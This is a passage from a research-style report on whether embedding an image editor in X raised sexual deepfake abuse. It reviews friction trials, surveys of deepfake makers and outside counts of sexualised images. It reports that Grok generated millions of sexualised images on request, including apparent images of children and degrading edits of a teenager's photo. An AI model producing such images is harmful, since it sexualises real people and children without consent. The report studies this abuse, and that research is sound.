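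Katsaros and colleagues found that users who saw the prompt once during the trial and users who saw it five times or more were equally likely to cancel their first prompted reply, at 11%. Frequent offenders were apparently no more determined at first than casual ones, although the threshold model suggests that an obstacle this slight should deter casual offenders more. But users became less likely to cancel or revise each time they saw the prompt again. An obstacle that people get used to would restrain frequent offenders less and less, and they write a disproportionate share of the offensive replies.

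There was also some evidence of imitation. Among replies by people outside the trial to tweets that qualified for the prompt, 2.9% were offensive if the tweet's author had seen the prompt and 3.1% if not. The statistical evidence for this relative fall of 5.8% is weaker than for the main result. The fall suggests that each offensive reply leads to some more, but far too few for a runaway cascade.

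### Warnings on the way to illegal images

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, studied behaviour closer to serious abuse. They used a honeypot, a fake website that lets researchers watch what visitors do. They set up a men's fitness site and drew visitors to it, mainly through social media adverts aimed at young Australian men. Alongside real adverts, the site showed one for a non-existent pornography site that offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman.

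A computer program randomly assigned each of the 528 people who clicked on the advert to one of three groups. The first went straight to the fake site's landing page. The second had to get past a full-screen warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. The third saw the same warning with a short animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested. The experiment measured whether people in each group clicked to enter the site. Those who did saw a message saying it was closed for maintenance.

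| Group | Clicked on the advert | Reached the landing page | Tried to enter | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% |

Both warnings reduced attempts to enter by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The groups were unequal in size because the program assigned each person to a group independently.

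The table also shows why counting the people who turn back at an obstacle can exaggerate its effect. About 45% of the second group left at the text warning, but the share who tried to enter was only 17 percentage points lower than in the group that saw no warning. Some of those who left at the warning would have left at the landing page anyway. Those who continued were more determined. About 78% of them tried to enter after the text warning and 80% after the animated one, compared with 64% of the people who reached the page without a warning. For the same reason, a platform that announced how many users had abandoned a request at a warning screen would overstate the abuse it had prevented.

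In an earlier trial on the fitness site, Prichard and colleagues used a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 50% of the 180 who saw a warning about either police monitoring or the criminal law.

These effects are much larger than the one on Twitter, but the obstacles were different. Twitter asked people to think again, while the honeypot warnings told them that they might be about to commit a crime. The second trial's warning also carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator. The researchers' explanation is that the warnings made the site seem riskier. Neither experiment included a blank screen that people had to click through, so the results don't separate the effect of an extra step from the effect of the message.

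The outcome also falls short of abuse, since nobody uploaded an image and some participants may only have been curious about the pornography. The researchers collected no personal details, though they think it likely that most participants were men aged 18 to 32. But the participants did not know they were in a study, which makes their behaviour more informative than survey answers.

The image-sharing trial also produced a figure more directly relevant to embedding, although it wasn't designed to measure this. The fitness site had visits from about 28,900 internet addresses, and 528 of those (1.8%) produced a click on the advert. If everyone who clicked had continued at the same rate as the group that saw no warning, about 1% of all visitors would have tried to enter the advertised site. These people had come to read about fitness and were shown the offer while there. The trial can't show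 how many would have looked for such a site on their own, and about a third of the visitors arrived through search engines, many of them probably drawn to the fitness site during the earlier trial. Still, 1% of a platform's users would be 10,000 people for every million.

### Free access where demand was low

The trials described so far all added something to a choice. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) instead removed an obstacle, the Chinese government's block on foreign websites. Reading the news is not misuse, but the experiment is a rare test of what happens when researchers give people free and easy access to something that was harder to get.

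The details come from Chen and Yang (2018), in a draft of the same paper. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already paid for software to get around the block, and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups:

| | No free software | Free software for 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| **No encouragement** | 185 | 313 |
| **Encouragement to read foreign news** | 328 | 650 |

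The software took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters describing foreign news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 at a time for answering quiz questions whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The main outcomes were whether students activated the software, what they then read, and how their knowledge and opinions changed.

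Free access alone had almost no effect on news reading. Only 55% of the students activated the software, whereas 86% of those who won a free video streaming account activated the account within a week. Even among students who used the software regularly, fewer than 5% often visited foreign news sites.

Encouragement raised activation by 14 percentage points. The newsletters alone did little to increase news reading, but once the quizzes began, students who had activated the software averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Much of this reading continued after the payments ended. At the end of the study, about 23% of the students who had received both the software and the encouragement paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that demand had been low because students underestimated the value of foreign news, not because they were afraid or uninterested in politics.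 In an American Economic Association article about the study, Yang said that people need to be told where to look for such information.

For image editing, the result supports the objection that easier access does little when few people want what it offers. The experiment also shows that demand can grow after people try something. The obvious counterparts on X were Musk's post urging people to use the feature and the public replies that showed it working. But neither involved payment, and in the Beijing experiment, information without payment had little effect.

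Among the same students, about 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the software to visit pornographic sites at least once, although the user agreement told them that the software logged their activity under a participant number instead of their name. Free access thus led to almost no news reading, but many students used it for pornography, which they evidently already wanted. The researchers could not see what students without the software did online, so the figures do not show how much pornography use increased in total. They do suggest that the effect of easier access depends heavily on what people get access to.

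The keenest users often do not wait for easier access. At the higher-ranked university, 22% of the participants already had the software. Chen and Yang left these students out of the randomised groups, so the results describe people whom the old obstacles, a small fee and some searching, had stopped. For sexual deepfakes, the equivalent group would be users who had never visited a nudify site.

Students also passed on some of what they learned. If one student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to spread the information through the student population unless many more students had both access and encouragement. But they could observe only roommates talking in private, and a public reply on a social network can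 reach far more people.

### Trials of access to generative AI

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied how easily people could reach a generative AI tool and then measured misuse. Researchers have randomised access to such tools for other purposes. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), for instance, is about how much students used AI and what they learned. Some students could use AI while they studied and others could not, and all completed tasks without it about a week later.

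*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave some of its customer service staff an AI assistant. Of those who received it, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Use increased as staff became familiar with the tool. The researchers therefore made two estimates. One compares everyone who had access, including people who ignored the assistant, with everyone who did not. The other is of the effect on those who used it because they had access.

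The access effect corresponds to the first of these. A study that looked only at people who pressed an edit button could show how they behaved, but not how many people the button attracted. The Alibaba trial also suggests that counts from a feature's first days may understate its eventual use, though they could overstate eventual misuse if novelty drives it.

### From one obstacle to several

The trials of prompts and warnings allow a rough calculation of what embedding might do. If an obstacle reduces the volume of misuse by a fraction r, taking it away should multiply the volume by 1 / (1 − r). For n obstacles of the same strength, the multiple is

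1 / (1 − r)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the three trials. The number five is only an example, and the calculation assumes that each obstacle stops the same share of the people who reach it.

| Obstacle | Share of volume it prevented | Multiple if one is removed | Multiple if five are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's prompt | 6.4% | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| Text warning about image sharing | 28% | 1.4 | 5 |
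| Warnings in the earlier honeypot trial | 32% | 1.5 | 7 |
| Animated warning about image sharing | 37% | 1.6 | 10 |

Removing one obstacle has a modest effect in every row. Removing several could have a small effect or a very large one, depending on which trial is the better guide. A 1.4-fold rise would be hard to detect among a social network's normal fluctuations, but a tenfold rise would be obvious.

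The larger figures are probably too high because they assume that every obstacle is equally strong. In the honeypot trial, the people who got past the warning were more determined than average, so a second warning would have stopped a smaller share of them. The same applies to any obstacles that deter the same people. Embedding also removes a different kind of obstacle, the effort of finding a site and uploading a photo, whereas the honeypot warnings threatened people with the law.

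Adding an obstacle and removing one may also not have equal and opposite effects. People who see a new prompt have already decided to act, and many continue out of habit or irritation, while those who come across a new button may not have thought of the act before.

The calculation could be too low mainly because the trials measured only what happens at the last step. Twitter's trial included only people who had already written an offensive reply, and the honeypot trials included only people who had already clicked on an advert. Both therefore held constant the number of people exposed, which is the term in the volume formula that embedding can increase most.

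The seriousness of the act matters as well. The Twitter trial counted rude or threatening replies, the honeypot trials counted clicks, and Chen and Yang recorded what students read. None of them counted completed acts of abuse against an identifiable person, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial that made such acts easier to count them. Conscience may deter nearly everyone from an act that most people consider seriously wrong, however easy it is, in which case friction would affect only a small minority. But some people may not see the act as seriously wrong, particularly when a mainstream company lets them do it with one click.

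## Surveys of who makes sexual deepfakes and why

In the threshold model, the effect of easier access depends on how many people would make an abusive image if it took a minute but not if it took half an hour. Surveys measure this group only indirectly, through the numbers of people who have made a sexual deepfake, have looked at one, or see nothing wrong with making one. If the group is large, its members are probably among those who have looked at sexual deepfakes or see nothing wrong with making them, but have not yet made one.

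### How many people say they have made one

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, asked 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 whether they had made, shared or threatened to share digitally altered sexual images since turning 18. They asked those who said yes whether the material included a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The results count only deepfake videos, so they leave out still images, including those from nudify sites. About 1.0% of respondents had made such a video, 0.7% had shared one and 1.0% had threatened to. The share who had done at least one of these things ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States.

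A later survey, reported in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026), covered photos as well as videos. One question asked how many times respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission (quoted in Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). In Britain, 6.1% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share such AI images, compared with 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States.

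The most detailed source on younger people is *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by Thorn, an American child-safety charity. Thorn asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" Only 24 said yes.

The highest rates come from the oldest survey, from 2019, before the current generation of image tools. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues report that about 8% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) gives details of the sample.

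| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Had done it | Had it done to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues, 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16–64 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Making, sharing or threatening to share any digitally altered sexual image | About 8% | 14.1% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | The same acts, deepfake videos only | 1.8% | 2.2% |
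| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Making a deepfake nude | 2% | 6% |
| Umbach and colleagues, published 2026 | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | The same acts as in 2019 and 2023, AI photos and videos | 3.2% | Not reported here |

The fourfold drop in rates between the 2019 and 2023 surveys probably comes mostly from differences in wording and in the countries surveyed. The 2019 survey counted any digital alteration. A real decline of that size is very unlikely, since the tools were improving over the same period. Rates from different surveys are therefore weak evidence of the trend.

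### Motives, and how makers found the tools

In the later Umbach survey, according to Hedrih, makers most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. People who shared images most often called it fun or a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers did it for money. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners. The young makers in Thorn's survey mentioned sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and dares from friends.

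Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten makers and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024. Makers over 35 were especially likely to mention curiosity about what the technology could do, and several makers remarked on how easy it was. Curiosity was seldom the only motive, since all ten had shared what they made. Revenge came up only in connection with partners, former partners and people who had turned someone down. Only victims mentioned money, and four of them described strangers who threatened to send fake images to their friends unless they paid.

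Friction probably deters people with some of these motives more than others. Someone who is curious or wants a quick laugh has little reason to spend half an hour making a deepfake, so these people seem the most likely to start because of an embedded tool. Someone who wants revenge is more likely to persist. One man Flynn and colleagues interviewed sent sexual deepfakes of a former partner to several workplace chat groups and to one that included her adult daughter. An extortionist would also put up with some friction, but could threaten more people if each image took less time to make.

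If sexual deepfakes become easier to make, people who want to impress their friends could make more of them or fewer. One maker said his friends were in awe of the image and asked how he had done it. An image that anyone can make with one click earns less admiration for skill, though friends may still find it funny.

Few makers seem to have had much trouble finding a tool. Of the 24 in Thorn's survey, 71% had learned of one through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link someone sent them. One of the Australian makers "literally Googled it", and another used a friend's subscriptions. But these makers all succeeded, so their answers can't show how many other people gave up or never thought of looking.

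### Willingness and tolerance

Fido, Rao and Harper (2022) asked people how willing they would be to make sexual deepfakes. According to Flynn and colleagues' summary of the results, people with higher levels of psychopathy, a trait that includes low empathy, judged making such images more leniently and were more willing to do it. Umbach and colleagues add that men were more likely than women to make them, and that participants judged an image more harmful if the maker shared it than if he kept it for his own sexual gratification. If potential makers think the same way, they may have fewer moral objections to using a tool that returns its results privately than one that publishes them.

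Crest Advisory, a consultancy, surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police. Almost one in 20 had made a deepfake, and more than one in ten, at least twice as many, said they would make one in future, according to Jacob Paul of the broadcaster LBC. Willingness was highest among people aged 25 to 34, a third of whom had made one or would, according to *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The question covered every kind of deepfake, including jokes and political satire, so the share willing to make a sexual one is presumably much smaller.

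More people tolerate non-consensual sexual deepfakes than are willing to make or use them. In the same survey, about 25% of people accepted or felt neutral about viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes without consent, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*. Protothema's *The normalization of digital sexism* (2025) divides them into 13% who saw nothing wrong and 12% who were neutral or unsure. Many of these people may have no interest in such images themselves.

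Tolerance also depends on the act. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Most of them strongly opposed anyone making or sharing one, but some were more accepting of people who sought them out. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) found that judgements also varied with who the target was, how the maker knew them and what the maker did with the image.

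All these figures describe past behaviour, general intentions or moral views. Estimating the marginal group directly would require asking a different question, such as whether people would make an image if it took one click, or if nobody could find out.

### Effort, conscience or law

Many more people look at sexual deepfakes than make them. In the later Umbach survey, 18% had deliberately viewed one, including 29% of men and 8% of women, while 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share one. If everyone in the smaller group was also a viewer, 14.8% of adults have viewed a deepfake but not made, shared or threatened to share one. If one in ten of them went on to do so once it became easy, the 3.2% would rise to about 4.7%. If half did, it would rise to about 10.6%. The first outcome resembles population A in the earlier example, and the second is closer to population B.

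The 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues gives some support to the idea that the effort required keeps some viewers from making deepfakes. It found that 2.9% of respondents had viewed deepfake pornography of ordinary people, but only 0.6% had made any and 0.5% had paid someone to make it. The researchers note that acts requiring more time, skill or resources were rarer.

Moral judgement could also explain this pattern. When respondents rated how far each act deserved to be a crime, they were most lenient about viewing. They judged sharing far more harshly than viewing, and paying for a deepfake more harshly than making one. People mostly condemn the acts that take more effort more strongly, so the low rate of making could reflect either effort or disapproval.

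Sharing is an exception, because it takes almost no effort once someone has the image. If effort were the only restraint, nearly every maker would share. In the 2023 survey, fewer people reported sharing (0.7%) than making (1.0%), which suggests something else held some makers back. But the difference could be due to chance, and all ten of the Australian makers had shared.

Tools became much easier to find and use after mid-2023, but the share of Americans who had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes was 2.6% in both Umbach surveys, even though the second also counted photos. This is mild evidence against the idea that a large group was held back only by how hard the tools were to use. But the surveys used different panels of respondents, and sampling error alone could hide a change of about one percentage point. In Australia, the rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%.

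The prevalence of other image abuse suggests that more people might make sexual deepfakes than have done so. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a ten-country survey, found that almost a quarter of respondents had suffered some form of image-based sexual abuse, such as having an intimate photo taken or shared without their consent. Altered images were the least common form. Some of those responsible for the other forms may have had no objection to making a deepfake but not yet tried. Seven of the ten deepfake makers whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had also committed abuse with real images.

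The law seems to have been a weak restraint. Umbach and colleagues found makers in countries with and without specific laws, although this can't show how many there would have been without such laws. *It Takes a Forum* found that many makers on internet forums knew the rules and were unconcerned by them. None of the ten Australian makers had faced a legal penalty, and police took no action when three victims went to them. Thorn reports that 19% of young Americans thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor.

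Conscience probably deters most people from making sexual deepfakes more than the difficulty of making them does, so an easier tool would probably make no difference to them. In all ten countries in the 2023 survey, the median respondent strongly disagreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a fake sexual video of them. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown.

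But people who disapprove of sexual deepfakes in general may still excuse their own. Several of the Australian makers agreed that sexual deepfakes could be harmful but thought theirs were harmless, because they were jokes or because the woman had already posted revealing photos. Flynn and colleagues also found that some shifted the blame to AI for making deepfakes so easy to create. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion that one-click access in a mainstream app can make the act seem less wrong.

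The surveys are consistent with the idea that most people would never make a sexual deepfake and a minority might, but the size of that minority is very uncertain.

### What self-reports miss

Making a sexual deepfake is shameful and often illegal, so some makers presumably deny it. Thorn promised anonymity and reassured respondents before each sensitive question, but it recruited those under 18 through their parents or carers, which may have made some of them cautious. Among young people, 6% said they had been targeted and 2% said they had made an image. Under-reporting by makers could explain the gap, but so could makers who targeted several people or were outside the age group. Some victims may not know that images of them exist, so the 6% could also be too low.

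Surveys can ask about other people so that respondents don't have to admit to making deepfakes themselves. In Thorn's survey, 7% of respondents said they personally knew someone who, as a minor, had made a deepfake nude of another minor. This figure can't be used to calculate how many minors have made such images, because a whole class may know the same person who did.

Errors can also inflate the rates, especially for rare behaviour. If 2% of people have really made an image and another 1% tick the wrong box or answer as a joke, the survey shows 3%, and a third of the apparent makers never made one. The British figures are hard to reconcile without errors or large differences between samples. Almost 5% of people in the Crest survey said they had made a deepfake of any kind, and *Behind the Deepfake* puts the figure at 8%. Yet 6.1% in the later Umbach survey admitted to making, sharing or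 threatening to share sexual deepfakes alone.

Estimates of how many teenagers are affected vary even more. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* describes a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, in which more than a third said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent. That is over five times Thorn's rate. The charity Internet Matters found that 13% of British teenagers had had an "experience" with a nude deepfake, which, according to DIGIT, included coming across one online. The California School Boards Association's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* reports that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made "AI pornography", a term that can include images of people who don't exist.

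Hypothetical answers can also be poor predictors of what people do. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people who had not been targeted said they would tell a parent or trusted relative if it happened, but only 34% of the 82 who had been targeted had done so. People may be no better at predicting whether they would make an image. One of the Australian makers, who had acted in anger after a break-up, said he was surprised by how far he had gone.

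The most useful evidence would be a survey that asked the same questions before and after a platform embedded an image editor. The Crest results appeared a month before the "Edit Image" button. Umbach and colleagues almost certainly collected the answers to their later survey before the button too, since they had published it by mid-February 2026. Thorn has surveyed young people every year since 2019, most recently in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). A later wave could provide a comparison if the questions stay the same.

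In early 2026, just after the launch of Grok's button, researchers surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 from across the country. At least one in 25 had suffered online sexual abuse involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had, according to *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), published by the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney. This was the first survey of its kind in Australia, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The question also covered the respondents' whole childhood, and Grok's button had existed for only a few weeks or months of that time.

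## Counting sexualised images made by Grok on X

The @Grok account posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them without relying on people to admit what they had done, as surveys do. Several outsiders published counts within weeks of the "Edit Image" button's launch. Their figures give a rough idea of how much sexualised material Grok produced and some clues about who asked for it.

The counts leave out what people made privately in Grok's own app and website. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Researchers also had limited access to X. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching sexualised images.

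### Five counts

The earliest of the five, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers the first days after the button appeared. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok, and an AI model judged that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and used Google's Gemini model to classify them. People appeared in 94% of the images, and 53% of all the images showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

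The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), CCDH reports that an AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images would be sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children.

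In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of *The New York Times* analysed far more images, 525,000 that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model identified images containing women, another classified those images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. Grok posted 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, according to the analytics company Tweet Binder, so the reporters applied the same share and estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

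Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, studied what the Grok account on X generated over 24 hours in the first full week of January. She identified about 6,700 images an hour as "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). These made up 85% of everything the account generated, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026).

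The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, counted requests instead of images. For *Grok'd*, it searched X for one hour on 7 January and found 1,168 requests to alter pictures of women and 457 to alter pictures of men. It classed 98% of the requests about women and 66% of those about men as sexualised. Many requests about men were meant to humiliate them in other ways, such as ethnic caricature, so a count of sexualised images misses some of the abuse.

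| Count | Period | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images, with no filter for content | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | Photorealistic people in underwear, swimwear or similar, in sexual positions or situations, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
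| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images @Grok posted | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | 1,625 requests selected by keyword | Sexualised requests | 98% for women, 66% for men |

### Why the shares differ

The counts differ partly because they cover different people. Conger and colleagues at the *Times* counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed people who looked like women. Those images made up 43% of the whole sample, close to the *Times* figure of 41%. If the same share of CCDH's sexualised images showed women, they would make up about 53% of its sample, and the gap between CCDH and the *Times* would shrink from 24 percentage points to 12.

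Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap between the estimates. CCDH counted images of anyone in swimwear, so an ordinary-looking beach photo would qualify. The *Times* called its estimate conservative. Its article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for sexual content and might not flag a plain picture of someone in a swimsuit. But CCDH was stricter in one respect, because it counted only photorealistic images, a condition Bouchaud does not mention.

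The two samples also cover different dates. Conger and colleagues say that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Most of Bouchaud's period came before that, and the *Times* sample came entirely after it. If requests became more sexual as the trend spread, Bouchaud's share would be lower than one from a later sample, even if both used the same definition.

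CIR's 98% is not comparable with the other shares. X's data interface limited what CIR could collect, so it chose posts by keyword, and a search for words associated with undressing will mostly find requests to undress people. CIR's percentages show how abusive requests about women differed from those about men, but they are almost no help in estimating how common such requests were.

Oh's figure is harder to explain. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the total, @Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, but CCDH's total averages 17,500 an hour. Either Oh studied a quiet day or her collection missed many images. If it missed a larger share of the harmless images than of the sexualised ones, 85% is too high.

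Converting the results to rates per minute shows how much the counts depend on coverage. The table also includes two smaller counts. One is an estimate for 31 December that Copyleaks, an AI detection company quoted by Indicator, called "conservative". The other is the Reuters count from 2 January, which Deepfake Watch, an Indian publication, says took place at peak usage.

| Count | What it measured | Per minute |
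|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Images it judged sexualised and non-consensual, in the stream it observed | 1 |
| Reuters | Requests to undress women | 10 |
| CIR | Requests selected by keyword | 27 |
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 112 |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 139 |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 190 |

The highest of the six rates is 190 times the lowest, although all six describe the same account within the same two weeks. The two highest come from studies that began with a total for all the images Grok posted, which makes them the better guide to the overall scale. The three lowest come from studies that watched or searched for only some of the images. These smaller counts are closer to abuse in the ordinary sense, because the studies looked for requests to undress someone or for signs that the person had not agreed.

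### How precise the estimates are

CCDH's total was about 4.62 million images, so each image in its sample represents 231. The sample included almost 13,000 sexualised images, so the sampling error is small. The 95% margin of error is about 31,000 either way on an estimate of 3 million.

Classification errors add more uncertainty than sampling does. CCDH reports that its tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. The score doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. If every mistake was a false alarm, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if every mistake was a missed image, it would be about 3.3 million. That range is roughly ten times as wide as the one from sampling, and it assumes that the tool did as well on this sample as in CCDH's test.

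The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so chance matters much more. For a rare event, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, which here is about 10. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 images in the sample.

Multiplying by 231 gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 around CCDH's figure of 23,338.

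The range accounts only for sampling error. CCDH's reviewers checked by hand that the people in these images were clearly under 18, which should have removed most false positives. They would still have missed children whom the AI-assisted search overlooked and teenagers whose age was unclear. They also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have kept some of the worst images out of the count. These problems would all make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on the total of 4.6 million, so if that total is 10% too high or too low, the estimate for children is too.

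Bouchaud's results suggest that the choice of method or dates affects the estimate more than chance does. Gemini classified 2% of the 20,000 images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these manually and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% in CCDH's. The same calculation gives a range of 19 to 41 images for Bouchaud's count, well below CCDH's 81 to 121, so the two studies were not measuring the same thing. CCDH's wider definition and later dates may account for the gap. Bouchaud's rate would imply about 7,000 images over CCDH's period instead of 23,000.

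### Why the counts don't establish consent

CCDH estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images, but did not determine how many were non-consensual. Its researchers saw only the finished images, without the requests or the original photos, so they could not tell whether an image was an edited photo or came from a text description alone, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person in it had agreed. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count as sexualised under CCDH's definition, though he shared it himself. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident database, nonetheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

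Sexualised images of children are always non-consensual, because a child cannot validly agree to be sexualised. To judge whether an adult consented, a researcher would need to know who is in the picture, who requested it and what the two had agreed. A classifier that looks at clothing and posture can't determine any of this.

The requests give some indirect evidence, since people nearly always tagged @Grok under someone else's post. But this covers questions to Grok as well as image requests, and those posts may show a celebrity, a fictional character or a person who has invited edits. Gemini recognised public figures in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or little-known influencers, if they were real.

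In one thread that Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit. Other users then asked for degrading and sexual versions, and Grok produced them. She had agreed only to the edit she requested, so even the original post may not be enough to establish consent, and a researcher would have to judge each image separately.

A smaller sample that includes the threads would reveal more about consent than a larger one that doesn't. By reading 1,000 randomly chosen threads, researchers could estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share in which someone sexualised another person's photo uninvited. They would miss some private agreements, such as those between partners, but probably not many.

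If only one in ten of CCDH's 3 million images sexualised a real person without consent, Grok would still have made 300,000 sexual deepfakes in 11 days. If half did, the total would be 1.5 million.

### Many occasional users or a prolific few

Most of the people who asked for images were probably men. Bouchaud found a face in 30% of the requesters' profile pictures, and software classed 83% of those faces as male. First names appeared in 27% of usernames, and 84% of those names were typically male. Most requesters showed neither a face nor a first name. The figures also cover people who asked for any kind of image, so the share of men could be different among those who asked for sexualised ones.

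The number of images each person made matters for the threshold model, in which easier access may bring in many new abusers or let a committed few do more. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok over sexualised images, including images of children. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that a company spokesperson blamed "bad actors" who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", a description that fits a committed few.

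The company's statement covered explicit images of real people and sexual images of minors, while the counts consist largely of people in bikinis and underwear, so the two are partly about different images. But CIR's data fit poorly with the idea that most requesters had to work hard. More than half the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. If users did need a workaround, anyone could copy it from another post.

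Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each. This average understates how many images each user made, because the sample was incomplete. Suppose Bouchaud had collected a random tenth of the images, which is probably too high given the millions that Grok posted. If everyone had made two images, the users in the sample would average only 1.05 each, because both of a user's images would seldom be included. If everyone had made the same number, an average of 2.4 would require about 20 images per user. More likely, many people made one or two and a minority made dozens.

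This reasoning assumes the sample was random, but Bouchaud says only that it had no content filter and was not exhaustive. If the collection often picked up several images from the same thread or the same few minutes, it would have caught more repeat requests than a random sample, and actual use would be lighter than the sample suggests.

CIR says that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse it recorded but doesn't give a figure. It looked more closely at the 20 most active accounts and at least partly located 16 of them, in the Americas, Europe, Asia and Africa. Six of the 20 had joined in 2025, but most were older, although CIR had suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were verified, which means their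 owners were paying subscribers. The risk of being identified did little to deter these users.

Better data exist on how often people use @Grok for ordinary purposes. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between 7 March and 28 May 2025. In the sample, 76.8% of users prompted the account once and only 1.46% did so five times or more. The most active 1% of users accounted for 8.56% of all prompts. Use was therefore spread across many people who each prompted the account only a few times, though sampling hides repeat use here too.

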